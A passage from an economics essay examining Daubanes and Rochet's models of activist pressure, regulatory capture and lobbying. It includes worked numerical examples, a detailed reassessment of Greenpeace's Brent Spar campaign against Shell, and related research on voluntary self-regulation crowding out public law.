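Daubanes and Rochet's condition leaves out one cost to the firm. If it lobbies, the activists stop trusting approvals and sometimes attack its good projects, which an honest regulator's approval would have protected. At σ = 20 the firm would lose 8 percent of its good projects this way, an average loss of about 0.67. Lobbying is then worth only about 0.6, so the firm would not pay 1.2 for it. At σ = 30 lobbying is still barely worthwhile, with a return of about 1.25. Because capture hurts a firm's reputation even when its projects are good, deterrence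 works over a wider range than their condition implies.

This deterrence works only if activists can see the lobbying. If they could not, and took every approval at face value, the firm could spend 1.2 on lobbying, get its bad projects approved and face no opposition, for a gain of 2. Activists would learn not to trust approvals, and honest approvals would no longer protect projects from opposition. Daubanes and Rochet state that activists can observe lobbying, and cite the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires companies in the United States to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Such reports are unlikely to include the kind of drinks and parties that investigators found at the Minerals Management Service.

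Regulators may also dislike being the target of a campaign. In the basic model they are indifferent to it, and need the same bias of 1.5 to approve a bad project. In an extension, Daubanes and Rochet let the regulator count the mobilisation as a cost, either because it wastes resources or because it embarrasses the agency. If the regulator gives the activists' costs as much weight as the activists do, at σ = 20 the firm needs a bias of 1.73. Securing that bias costs the firm 1.39 and is worth only 1.26, so it is no longer worth lobbying.

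### Three regimes

The relative cost of influence and the opacity of the industry together determine which of three situations, or regimes, an industry is in.

If influence is expensive, with i above 1.33 for a project of size 1, the firm does not lobby whether or not anyone is watching. The regulator therefore approves only good projects, and activists would find nothing to oppose.

If influence is cheaper but the activists are well informed, the firm would lobby without them, but their presence deters it. The example with σ = 10 is an instance of this case.

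If influence is cheap and the industry is opaque, the firm lobbies despite the activists. The regulator approves everything, and the activists stop some bad projects and a few good ones. They mobilise only in this regime. A firm facing activists at σ = 10 would also be in this regime if i fell below 0.36, because even a slim chance of getting a bad project through is worth lobbying for when influence is cheap enough.

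Activists in the model enter an industry whenever doing so improves the outcome by their own standards. Daubanes and Rochet set the cost of entry at zero, so activists enter exactly when the industry would lobby without them. They gain the most where their entry deters lobbying, because all the bad projects disappear and they spend nothing on mobilising. They still gain where the firm lobbies regardless, because they mobilise only when they expect a project to do enough harm to justify the cost. At σ = 20, entry is worth 0.43 to them on average. It may not benefit society, because social welfare includes all of the lost profit.

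Daubanes and Rochet argue that activism grew because bigger projects took industries out of the regime where regulators need no help, and because the internet lowered σ by making it easier to find out what companies were doing.

The assumption that entry costs activists nothing matters most when activists deter lobbying. To deter it, a group must follow the industry closely and be ready to mobilise, which takes paid staff every year. But a group that succeeds has no visible victory to show its donors, who may conclude that the industry doesn't need watching. If they stop giving, the firm will start to lobby again.

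### Campaigns that never happen

In all three regimes, activists either stay quiet or mobilise strongly enough that the firm gives up at once, so no campaign ever takes place. In reality, companies do concede after campaigns. Shell gave up the Brent Spar plan after weeks of falling sales. Daubanes and Rochet acknowledge that Citigroup, Starbucks and Dunkin' Donuts also conceded only after harmful campaigns, and the Citigroup conflict inspired the two-stage set-up.

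Campaigns become possible if the damage fades quickly once a firm concedes. Suppose that ω is 0.2. The firm now escapes 80 percent of the damage by conceding, so it will concede once the damage reaches 12.5. This makes it more willing to wait and see. If the activists mobilise at 20, the firm carries on, because it can hope for a weak campaign and back down if it meets a strong one. To make it give up at once, they need a mobilisation of

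m = vq/√(ω(1 − ω))

which here is 25. But they also have a new option. They could mobilise at a strength between 12.5 and 25, launch the campaign, and hope to do enough damage to make the firm concede.

Would they ever choose this? Let B be what the activists gain if the project stops, before counting their costs, and let ĥ be the damage at which the firm concedes. After an intermediate mobilisation the project survives with probability ĥ/m, so the activists expect to lose Bĥ/m + γm. The best choice of m brings this loss down to 2√(γĥB). That is better than doing nothing, which loses them B, only if

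B > 4γĥ

And it is better than forcing the firm to give up at once only if

B < γĥ(1 − ω)/(4ω)

Both conditions can hold together only if 4 < (1 − ω)/(4ω), which means ω must be below 1/17, or about 6 percent. The firm would have to escape more than 94 percent of the damage by conceding. This result appears in the July 2016 version and the 2019 appendix.

Even then, campaigns would be rare. At ω = 0.05, the activists in the example would choose one only if they estimated the harm at between about 16.4 and 18. At an estimate of 17, they would mobilise at a level of about 22 and have a 52 percent chance of making the firm concede. If their estimate were above that range, they would mobilise hard enough to win outright, and if it were below, they would do nothing.

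Daubanes and Rochet reply that visible campaigns are "only the tip of the iceberg". They argue that most companies quietly change their conduct when they sense that activists are preparing, and that boycotts are famous because outsiders notice them. Some evidence supports the idea that pressure can work early in a dispute. ProMarket's *NGOs Seek Exposure First to Influence Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) describes a study of NGO campaigns around companies' annual meetings. Campaigns about six months before a meeting are too early to affect the votes, but shareholders more often withdraw their proposals afterwards because they have reached a settlement with the company. An NGO had already criticised these companies in public, so the study does not measure how many companies give way before any criticism appears.

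The reply explains why there might be few campaigns compared with quiet concessions, but in the model there should be no campaigns. A better explanation may be that firms misjudge their opponents. The firm in the model knows exactly how much damage the activists could do, but Shell can hardly have known in advance how far its German sales would fall. A firm that underestimates this damage will go ahead with its project, face a worse campaign than it thought possible, and perhaps then concede. It will also overestimate the value of lobbying, because it expects to get more of its bad projects past the activists than it can. If so, activists may need to win a few public campaigns before their presence deters firms.

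## When activism helps society and when it harms it

Activist pressure can stop a project that would have done serious harm, but it can also stop a good project that activists misread. In Proposition 6 of the 2016 version of their paper, Daubanes and Rochet work out when society gains on balance. The answer depends on whether the firm still lobbies once activists are watching.

If activists deter industry from lobbying, society always gains, because the regulator stays honest and nobody spends anything on influence or mobilisation. Since the activists never have to act, this holds even if they are badly informed or hostile to profit.

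If the firm lobbies anyway, the activists have to earn their keep by stopping projects, and then they help only if campaigning is cheap enough and the industry transparent enough. The condition on cost is

γ < (cH − v)/2v

Stopping a project takes a mobilisation worth twice its profit, which costs the activists 2γv per unit of size. Stopping a bad project saves society cH − v. In the running example, the saving is 15 and the cost is 20γ, so activism can help society only if γ is below 0.75. Above that, even activists who never made a mistake would spend more than they saved society. How transparent the industry has to be for activism to help depends on the group.

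### A hostile group in the running example

The activists in the earlier calculations discounted profit by 20 percent. Suppose a more hostile group replaces them, with a β of 0.6 and a γ of 0.25. It counts a profit of 10 as only 4, and stopping a project costs it 5, so it stops a project when the expected harm is at least (1 + 0.5 − 0.6) × 10 = 9. Society counts the full profit of 10 as well as the 5, so it would want a project stopped only if the expected harm was at least 15. The group therefore stops projects that society would rather keep whenever it expects a harm between 9 and 15.

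Suppose again that the errors in the group's readings follow a bell curve. At σ = 10, the group stops 83 percent of the bad projects that a captured regulator approves and 12 percent of the good ones. At σ = 20, it stops 62 percent of the bad ones and 23 percent of the good ones.

When i is 0.8, the bias the firm needs costs 1.2. Daubanes and Rochet calculate that this bias is worth only 0.35 to the firm if the group has good information and 0.75 if it has poor information, so the firm does not lobby in either case. When i is 0.2, the bias costs 0.3 and the firm buys it in both cases.

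| Cost of influence (i) | Welfare without activists | Welfare with activists, σ = 10 | Welfare with activists, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the top row, each bad project that the group stops saves society 15 and costs 5 in mobilisation, a net gain of 10. Each good project that it stops loses society 6 and costs the same 5, a net loss of 11. Good projects are four times as common as bad ones, so the group helps only if

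0.2 × ΦH × 10 > 0.8 × ΦL × 11

which means that ΦH/ΦL must be greater than 4.4. The group has to be at least 4.4 times as likely to stop a bad project as a good one. At σ = 10 the ratio is 6.7 and welfare rises by 0.57. At σ = 20 it is 2.7 and welfare falls by 0.78. The group passes the test as long as σ is below about 13.

A group can pass this test despite making many mistakes, because a bad project does much more harm than a good one does good. At σ = 10, 37 percent of the projects the group stops are good, and it would break even at about 48 percent.

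In this example, activists add nothing when influence is expensive. They help most at middling prices, where their presence deters lobbying, and they help little or do harm when influence is very cheap. The numbers are invented, but the pattern has a general cause. Deterring lobbying recovers everything that capture destroys, while stopping projects one at a time recovers only some of it and takes resources.

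The top row uses Daubanes and Rochet's condition for lobbying, which leaves out the good projects that the firm loses to distrustful activists. Against a group this quick to mobilise, that loss is about 1 at σ = 10 and 1.8 at σ = 20, more than the firm gains from lobbying. A firm that counted this loss would not lobby against either group even if influence were free, and the top row would also read 4.8. At i = 0.2, it would lobby only if σ were above roughly 80. At σ = 100, the group stops 17 percent of the bad projects and 12 percent of the good ones, and lowers welfare by about 0.7. So activists can do harm, but only in a much murkier industry than the table suggests, or where the regulator's sympathy does not depend on the firm's lobbying, as with bank supervisors who share the bankers' outlook.

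Daubanes and Rochet conclude from the result that the growth of activism over recent decades was good for society if γ and σ fell far enough, but they do not estimate either. The growth of projects has the opposite effect, because in their account it made influence relatively cheaper, and cheap influence pushes an industry into the top row.

### Why harm takes both noise and bias

An unbiased group, with a β of zero, always passes the test. With γ at 0.25 its threshold is 15, the same as society's, so it mobilises only when it expects a harm of at least 15. If a project does either 4 or 25 of harm, the odds that it is bad must therefore be at least 11 to 10. The odds were 1 to 4 before the activists had any information, so a reading must be at least 4.4 times as likely to come from a bad project as from a good one. This is true of every reading on which the group acts, so ΦH/ΦL, the ratio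 for all those readings together, is always above 4.4. An unbiased group with poor information acts less often, but on average it still does good when it acts.

The hostile group acts even when a reading is only 1.25 times as likely to come from a bad project as from a good one. If its information is good, this does little damage, since most readings point clearly one way or the other. If its information is poor, many readings are ambiguous, and the group acts against those projects anyway. Activism therefore does much harm only when the group is both biased and poorly informed. In Daubanes and Rochet (2019), activists ignore profit altogether, so every group is biased and none is guaranteed to be harmless.

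A hostile group is sometimes better for society than an unbiased one. At σ = 20, an unbiased group stops only 19 percent of bad projects, so when i is 0.8 the firm still finds it worthwhile to pay 1.2 to lobby, and welfare is about 0.74. A hostile group with the same information deters the firm from lobbying, which restores welfare to 4.8. Prejudice makes the hostile group a poor judge of projects, but also makes capture less profitable, and at that price of influence the second effect is much larger.

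Lower campaign costs (γ) don't always raise welfare either. Daubanes and Rochet's proof that activists do less for welfare as γ rises treats the chances of stopping a project as independent of γ, but those chances depend on the activists' threshold, which contains γ. If γ doubles to 0.5, the hostile group's threshold rises from 9 to 14, making the group more selective. At σ = 20 and i = 0.2, the welfare loss it causes shrinks from 0.78 to 0.27. When the same group has good information, at σ = 10, the welfare gain falls from 0.57 to 0.05.

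Courts and lawmakers can raise γ. Daubanes and Rochet mention UFC, a French consumer association that called for a boycott of Shell after the wreck of the oil tanker *Amoco Cadiz* and had to pay a fine matching Shell's estimated lost sales. A penalty that large discourages careful groups as well as reckless ones.

### The Brent Spar, weighed up

Daubanes and Rochet cite Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar as a project that activists were wrong to stop. Checking this claim requires estimates of each option's cost and harm, which Shell had to supply to get its permit.

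*OIL 'RIG' DISPOSAL* (1995), a briefing for British MPs by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, gives Shell's estimate that sinking the platform in the deep Atlantic would cost £12 million. Turning it on its side and breaking it up on land would cost £46 million and carry about six times the risk of a fatal injury. The assessments found the environmental harm negligible either way. The energy minister, Tim Eggar, told Parliament that the work took three years and began with 13 options, of which officials studied six in detail and two exhaustively (Hansard, 1995). His department approved the sinking in December 1994.

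In the model, the project is sinking the platform, and v is the £34 million this was expected to save. By the economists' measure, the boycott was right only if sinking the platform would have done outsiders over £34 million more harm than breaking it up.

The amount of oil on board was the most famous part of the dispute, and Daubanes and Rochet's two working papers give different figures for Greenpeace's estimate. The 2013 paper puts it at 5,500 tonnes, while the 2016 paper says Greenpeace claimed 5,000 tons "instead of 50". The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste* also gives 5,500 tonnes for Greenpeace, compared with 53 for Shell and 74 to 103 for an audit by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification body that Shell hired after Greenpeace complained about the lack of independent checks. Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995)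 gives Greenpeace's figure as 5,000, so the difference is probably rounding.

The "instead of 50" is wrong, though, because it treats Shell's estimate as the true amount. Even the audit's estimate was too low. After the platform had been cut up and cleaned, Shell reported 150 tons of oil, according to Marine Link's *Controversial Brent Spar Disposal Costs Soar* (1999). Greenpeace's figure was therefore more than 35 times the actual amount, and Shell's was about a third of it. The auditors also suspected that the light fittings contained up to eight kilograms of PCBs, a group of persistent toxic chemicals, while Shell had estimated less than 20 grams.

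Schoon (1995), in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*, explains how Greenpeace erred. The activists lowered containers down vent pipes into the storage tanks, found oil, and concluded that it filled the top 60 feet of the tanks. They had probably scooped up oil trapped in the pipes. Their estimate looks just like the model's noisy signal with a very large error.

Greenpeace's wrong figure for the oil on Shell's platform may have added to the pressure at the end, but it did not start the campaign. The activists took their samples while they were occupying the platform, so the samples cannot have been the reason for the occupation. Schoon reports that Greenpeace relied almost entirely on Shell's own published figures during the campaign. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) quotes an apology from Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, for a letter giving Shell's directors the wrong figure.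 He sent the letter on 19 June, one day before Shell gave way. By then the boycott was under way, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had asked the British prime minister to make Shell stop, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Land Ho' for Sludge-Filled Oil Rig in the North Sea* reported.

Greenpeace objected to the dumping itself. Rice, a deep-sea biologist on the scientific group that reviewed the affair at the government's request, writes in *The beached buoy* (1996) that Greenpeace opposed all dumping in the oceans on principle and could therefore dismiss its error about the oil as irrelevant. Greenpeace's head of science told Schoon that she still felt "extremely comfortable" about the campaign. If no information about the oil would have changed Greenpeace's position, it was extremist in Daubanes and Rochet's sense, and their model does not cover their best-known example of a mistaken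 campaign.

The case for sinking had faults, but they don't make the campaign right. Two marine scientists whose laboratory knew the area best complained that a report commissioned by Shell wrongly said relatively few species lived in the deep sea, and ignored undersea storms that might carry pollution upwards. The government had not consulted them. Rice found "glaring errors" in the consultants' work, and Times Higher Education reported that much of the documentation was classified, so outside scientists couldn't check it. But the review group concluded that sinking a structure like this would have a small global impact, with appreciable effects only within a few square kilometres. Rice concluded that Shell had been right for the wrong reasons.

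Breaking up the platform cost £41 million, almost twice the £21.5 million estimated for the scheme Shell chose, according to Marine Link. edie's *Shell questions the environmental and financial costs of dismantling Brent Spar* puts the total at £60 million, including the preparations for sinking the platform. The work also used more than twice as much energy, net of savings, as a study had predicted for disposal at sea. Nobody was injured in 330,000 hours of work, and parts of the hull were reused as the base of a quay in Norway. But Shell spent tens of millions of pounds to avoid a harm that most of the scientists considered slight, so by Daubanes and Rochet's measure the boycott was a mistake.

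The best argument for Greenpeace is that dumping the Brent Spar could have set a precedent. About 50 other deep-water installations were due for the same kind of assessment. When an MP asked what research the government had commissioned on the combined effect of dumping 50 to 60 structures, Eggar only referred to an earlier reply (Hansard, 1995). *Sound bites, science and the Brent Spar* (1995), a paper by marine scientists, noted that other scientists thought the implications for other platforms could not be ignored, though Shell maintained that the Spar was unique. In 1998, 15 countries agreed to end the dumping of platforms in the region. If the boycott helped bring about that agreement, it affected far more than one platform.

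But the costs grow with the benefits. According to the parliamentary briefing, clearing everything from the seabed, including pipelines, could cost an extra £3 billion, with taxpayers bearing two-thirds of it. The precedent would justify the boycott only if 50 sinkings did much more than 50 times the harm of one. Nobody had shown this, though the government doesn't seem to have investigated it thoroughly.

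One bad campaign is weak evidence about activism in general. In the example, the group that raised welfare was wrong more than a third of the time, and its mistakes would have looked as embarrassing as this campaign. Judging real groups requires knowing how many bad projects they stopped for each good one, and famous cases are a poor sample for estimating that ratio.

### What the measure leaves out

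The welfare measure adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them, and this matters even for the Brent Spar. Shell told the minister that it would absorb the extra cost of disposal on land (Hansard, 1995), while the extra risk of injury fell on the workers who took the platform apart.

In the running example, whether activists help or harm society depends on how much harm to outsiders counts relative to profit. If £1 of harm counts the same as £1 of profit, the hostile group at σ = 20 lowers welfare from 1.5 to 0.72. If £1 of harm counts as £1.20, the group leaves welfare unchanged, and at £1.50 it clearly raises welfare. Anyone who weighs harm that heavily would not consider this group very biased. β measures how far a group's weights are from the weights economists use, which they choose as much for convenience as from conviction.

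The measure fits catastrophes badly. In the model, the regulator sees the harm before deciding, and a larger harm takes a larger bias to approve. A project that did 250 of harm would need a bias of 24, which would cost the firm 4.8 even at an i of 0.2, more than it could ever gain. The model therefore implies that the most harmful projects are the safest from capture. That may be true of visible harms, but a regulator deciding on an oil well can see only the chance of a blowout. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 25,000 counts as an average harm of 25, so a bias of 1.5 is enough to get the well approved, the same as for a project certain to do 25 of harm.

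The measure treats those two projects as equal. Many people wouldn't, because a firm that earns 10 might cover a loss of 25 over time but could never cover one of 25,000. Stopping projects that risk the larger loss is therefore more valuable than the test with 4.4 suggests. These projects are also harder for activists to judge, because they must estimate the odds of something that may never have happened, and their readings will be very noisy.

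The model also leaves out the value of waiting when a decision is irreversible. Eggar told Parliament that the Brent Spar would probably corrode over about 4,000 years at the bottom of the Atlantic. If scientists had later found a reason to regret sinking it, raising it from more than 2,000 metres would hardly have been practical. Stopping the sinking left Shell free to reconsider, and by October 1995 it had received over 200 unsolicited proposals for the platform. The model treats a stopped project as finished and an error in either direction as equally permanent. Where wrongly stopping a project can be reversed and wrongly allowing it cannot, a group that errs towards stopping projects does less harm than the model estimates. This matters little for the Brent Spar, because the likely harm was so small, but it would matter much more if the stakes were high.

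The most serious difficulty is that the measure needs an agreed idea of harm. In the model, c is a fact, and activists differ from regulators only in how clearly they see it and how much they care about profit. The parliamentary briefing describes another kind of disagreement. British policy treated the sea as one part of the environment, to be managed along with land and air, while some other countries thought it deserved special protection, including a complete bar on certain wastes if necessary. An audit could not settle that disagreement. Daubanes and Rochet's remedy for mistaken campaigns is more transparency, but the audit provided a lot of it and did not change Greenpeace's mind.

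Rice argues that talk of radioactivity, heavy metals, oil and PCBs swayed the public, and that the principle did not. He calls it a subtle dishonesty to campaign on such fears while objecting for a different reason. If he is right, better information reaching motorists in May could have weakened the boycott, even though it would not have changed Greenpeace's convictions. An activist group needs the public to do the damage, so the public's information matters at least as much as the group's own, but the public in the model has none.

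## Does activism replace regulation or strengthen it?

Greenpeace's Brent Spar campaign, which included a boycott, blocked a plan that a regulator had approved. A few years later, 15 governments agreed to stop dumping oil platforms at sea, so there was more public regulation than before. Whether activism is a "substitute" for regulation therefore depends on which of the word's three meanings one has in mind.

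People who call activism a substitute for regulation mean different things. Some mean that activists turn up where regulation has failed, and others that activists can do the regulator's job, so that society could manage without the regulator. Economists often mean that the two displace each other, so that more activism leads to less regulation. A campaign can fit one meaning and not another. If the neighbours of a dry cleaner campaign because the inspector has been bribed, they are acting where regulation has failed. They aren't doing the inspector's job, because they still can't inspect the shop in the next street. And if the town responds by appointing a better inspector, their campaign has produced more regulation.

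Daubanes and Rochet's later model supports only the idea that activism fills gaps in regulation. They call activism a complement to public regulation, and so reject the idea that it could do the regulator's whole job. Economic models disagree on whether activism displaces regulation.

### A captured regulator who expects a boycott

Daubanes and Rochet's first model, from 2013, is about safeguards that cost a company money and bring it no benefit. Their example is dismantling an old oil platform. Another would be a filter that keeps a dry cleaner's vapour out of the flats upstairs. Suppose the filter costs the owner 10. The inspector knows what it is worth to the neighbours and can order the owner to install it.

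An honest inspector orders every filter worth at least its cost of 10. A captured inspector with the bias of 1.5 from the running example counts that cost as 25, and so orders only filters worth at least 25.

The activists roughly estimate what the filter is worth and demand it whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed level. To win, they have to threaten damage equal to the cost of the filter. Suppose preparing the threat costs them 0.2 per unit of damage, or 2 in total.

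The inspector decides first. Take a filter worth 17, and suppose the activists would have an 80 percent chance of forcing the owner to install it. If the inspector orders it, the result by the inspector's own reckoning is 17 − 25 = −8. If the inspector does nothing, there is an 80 percent chance that the owner installs the filter anyway, after a mobilisation that has cost 2. The inspector values that outcome at −10, so doing nothing is also worth −8 on average. For any filter worth more than 17, the inspector prefers to give the order. If p is the activists' chance of winning, the inspector orders filters worth at least

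25 − 2p/(1 − p)

In the table, the right-hand column gives the bias of an inspector who would make the same decisions with no activists around.

| Activists' chance of winning (p) | Least valuable filter the inspector orders | Equivalent bias without activists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 17 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 7 | −0.3 |

A captured regulator is still biased, but therefore behaves, in Daubanes and Rochet's phrase, "as if he was less biased". If the filter is probably coming anyway, ordering it at least avoids the waste of a fight. This restraint on the regulator depends on campaigns using up resources. If mobilising used none, the inspector in this example would go back to demanding a value of 25, however strong the activists were.

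Activists in this model make public regulation work better. They also depend on it, because a filter costs society 12 when activists have to force the owner to fit it and only 10 when an inspector orders it. Activists make it cheaper for lawmakers to counter capture, too. Suppose the law pays the owner a subsidy of 5 for a filter that the inspector orders, and each pound of subsidy costs society an extra 30 pence because taxes cause harm. An inspector who favours the owner likes the subsidy, and so will order filters of lower value. Without activists, the subsidy lowers the minimum value from 25 to 19. If activists have an even chance of winning, it lowers the minimum from 23 to 11. The subsidy has twice the effect with activists because the owner gets it only if the inspector acts before they do.

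In the table, activists' mistakes can also become official orders. When the activists are 90 percent likely to win, the inspector orders filters that cost 10 and are worth 7. An honest inspector would do the same, since imposing a bad safeguard without a fight does less harm than imposing it after one. In the extreme case, where the activists know exactly what each safeguard is worth and the regulator cares only about the firm, the regulator adopts the activists' standard. Society gains only if that standard is close to what the safeguard costs.

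The effect is weaker if the activists consider why the inspector hasn't ordered the filter. The inspector has seen its true value, so the lack of an order suggests that it isn't worth a great deal. Activists who draw this conclusion campaign less often, and the inspector has less to fear from them. Daubanes and Rochet show this in an extension of their model. In the main version, the activists ignore the inspector's decision.

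The paper's real-world example is fracking in the United States, where it suggests that suspicions of lax, industry-friendly regulation helped start the protests. By 2013, California and Alaska were moving towards tighter rules. This sequence fits the model, but officials in those states may have been responding to voters, whom the model leaves out.

### Voluntary promises and the threat of law

In the 2013 model, the company gains nothing by installing the filter before the inspector decides. Real companies often restrict themselves voluntarily, hoping to avoid a rule. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study a company that can restrict itself at any time, while activists can start or stop a boycott and a regulator can impose a rule. They find that private politics helps activists and hurts firms when there is no active regulator, but has the opposite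 effect when there is one.

The first result arises because a company with no regulator to fear restricts itself only to prevent or end a boycott. Its ability to commit itself makes it worth targeting, since without that ability it could not give the activists what they want.

Egorov and Harstad assume that a public rule costs the regulator and the company more than a voluntary restriction does, since the regulator has to monitor the company and the company has to fill in forms. Both would therefore rather the company restricted itself. If it couldn't, the regulator would immediately impose the rule the activists want, but since it can, the regulator has a reason to wait.

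Suppose the restriction is worth 10 a year to the regulator, enforcing a rule would use up 2 of that, and the regulator discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Imposing the rule today is then worth 8 a year. By Egorov and Harstad's formula, waiting is just as good for the regulator if the company adopts the restriction at a rate of 20 percent a year. The company has no reason to move faster, so if the regulator kept waiting, the restriction would take five years to arrive on average. The regulator loses as much from the delay as it saves on enforcement. The company gains because it puts off the cost of complying and may avoid a rule's paperwork, while the activists wait longer for the restriction.

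Egorov and Harstad (2015), an earlier version of the article, is explicit that the company's ability to make a promise the regulator hopes for hurts the activists. The boycott is still useful because, in the model, a regulator is more likely to step in during one. Their example is the campaign against Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula to mothers. Egorov and Harstad (2013) report that Nestlé occasionally made minor concessions and then went back on them. The campaign failed as private politics but helped bring about a law in 2003, when the Indian government effectively banned Nestlé's promotions of breast-milk substitutes and feeding bottles.

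Egorov and Harstad find that activism and regulation displace each other across a whole industry or country. Boycotts start less often and end sooner where the regulator is more active, and the regulator steps in less where activists are more active. They note that this fits the pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two also differ in their courts, parties and trade unions.

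A fully captured regulator resembles the case with no regulator. Egorov and Harstad call a regulator "active" if it would impose the rule when the company did nothing, which the captured regulator in the running example would never do. The company then has only the activists to fear. Their pressure works in the activists' favour, and there is no public rule for it to displace.

In the more awkward case of partial capture, suppose the industry's influence leads the regulator to value the restriction at 4 a year instead of 10. Imposing the rule is still barely worthwhile, yielding 2 a year after costs. But by the same formula, the regulator will now wait if the company adopts the restriction at a rate of 5 percent a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. This regulator never rejects a rule, but it is patient with voluntary promises, and an outsider would find that hard to tell from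 ordinary caution.

In Daubanes and Rochet's 2013 model, a partly captured regulator requires more of the company when it faces activists, because an early order avoids a campaign. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the regulator is indifferent to boycotts but wants to avoid the expense of enforcing a rule, so it waits for the company to act first. Activism is therefore more likely to strengthen regulation when officials want to avoid campaigns and have no voluntary offer from the industry to wait for.

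### How self-regulation crowds out law

A voluntary offer can also persuade people not to demand a law. This is a form of crowding out, in which private action weakens the demand for public regulation or the chance of getting it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the classic model.

Consumers in their model dislike an industry's pollution and could lobby for a law to limit it. They would first have to inform themselves and organise, then outspend or at least answer the industry's lobbyists. The companies move first and can voluntarily cut pollution just enough that lobbying is no longer worth the trouble.

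Suppose that without voluntary cuts, consumers could spend 30 on lobbying to win a law worth 100 to them, for a net gain of 70. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth 75, consumers could still lobby, and would end up with total cuts worth perhaps 103 after spending 28. That would also leave them with 75, so they don't lobby. Pollution is higher than it would have been under the law, because the cuts are worth 75 instead of 100, but consumers are better off by 5. The companies are better off too, or they wouldn't have made the cuts.

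The figures are invented, but the conclusion that both sides gain is Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's. It holds if neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. It also depends on the voluntary cuts being binding, which the model assumes, for example because the company has built them into its machinery. If companies could undo the cuts once consumers stopped pushing for a law, consumers would have given up the law for nothing, which is roughly how Nestlé's critics came to see its concessions.

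Both sides can also gain from an outcome that is not the best for society. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett find that lobbying produces too little pollution control, because there are many consumers and each leaves the lobbying to others. Voluntary cuts may move pollution control closer to the best level for society or further from it.

If consumers' cost of organising is very high, they pose no threat and companies do nothing. As the cost falls, companies clean up more. If it falls far enough, buying consumers off may become too expensive, and companies may stop cleaning up voluntarily and fight the law instead. The working paper by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) therefore warns that governments that pay for consumer advocates could leave consumers worse off by replacing cheap self-regulation with expensive political battles.

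The same paper tests whether companies pollute less when they face a threat of regulation. From 1987 to 1992, releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the United States fell by 40 percent, although the government did not regulate them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compared states over these years, measuring the threat by membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Since people who care about the environment may avoid polluted states, they used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting instead of actual membership. States with more members per person had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the polluting industries.

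This is reasonable evidence that organised environmentalists make companies cleaner, but weaker evidence about why. A company in a state with many Sierra Club members might fear a new law, but it might equally fear bad publicity, and the data can't separate the two. The study also doesn't show that the cuts prevented any law. Showing that would require evidence about the people who would have demanded one.

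Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, and tested how each group responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups. The reaction of activists and officials is striking, since both might be expected to recognise a token gesture.

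Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that voluntary programmes take the most pressure off lawmakers when every company in an industry joins. This complicates one of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's recommendations, to let companies coordinate their voluntary cuts without fear of competition law. Coordination is good in their model because it produces more cuts, but it may also make regulation less likely. Whether the public benefits overall depends on how close the voluntary programme comes to the rule it prevents, and the programmes in the experiments were modest.

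Malhotra thinks the tactic is used well beyond environmental issues. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), he suggests that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing too far, may help ward off a tax.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When companies announced a change, public support for a law requiring it could rise, though the effect depended on people's political leanings. One explanation, which Dana and Nadler had considered in advance, is that the announcement makes people see the issue as needing regulation.

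Both results can be right, because the studies asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what the companies had volunteered. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to do what some were already doing. If a supermarket chain has stopped selling eggs from caged hens, a ban on cages looks practical, and a much tougher law on animal welfare may look unnecessary. On this reading, a campaign that wins only part of a reform makes a law requiring the rest less likely, while one that persuades a few companies to adopt the full reform may help to make it law.

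Companies that have given in may even join the campaign for the law. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists deliberately force individual firms to cut their pollution. A firm that has had to pay for cleaner production wants its rivals to pay too, so it switches from opposing regulation to supporting it. Activists using this strategy would be trying to split the industry's lobby through private politics. This gives them a reason to target companies one at a time, whereas Malhotra and colleagues' findings give companies a reason to act together.

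### Private standards in strong and weak states

If activists could do a regulator's job, their victories should matter most where the state is weakest. Private standards are now widespread. Dana and Nadler cite an estimate that private certification schemes, adopted partly because of pressure from NGOs, govern 14 percent of the world's temperate rainforests and 7 percent of its fisheries. Many brands also impose codes of conduct on their suppliers' factories, often in countries with few labour inspectors.

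*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2015) used audits of supplier factories in many countries to find out where factories kept to the labour standards set by their foreign buyers. Factories complied better in countries that took an active part in the treaties of the UN's International Labour Organization and had strict labour laws and a free press. They also complied better when their buyers came from countries with wealthy and socially conscious consumers. Cust and colleagues (2023), who studied oil drilling in forests, also conclude that private standards work better where public institutions are strong.

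The consumer result suggests that private pressure has some effect of its own. The other findings count against the idea that codes can replace a missing state, since factories comply least where workers most need protection. But they don't quite prove that strong states make codes more effective, because a factory in a country with strict labour laws would meet much of a buyer's code just by obeying the law, and would pass the audit even if the code had changed nothing.

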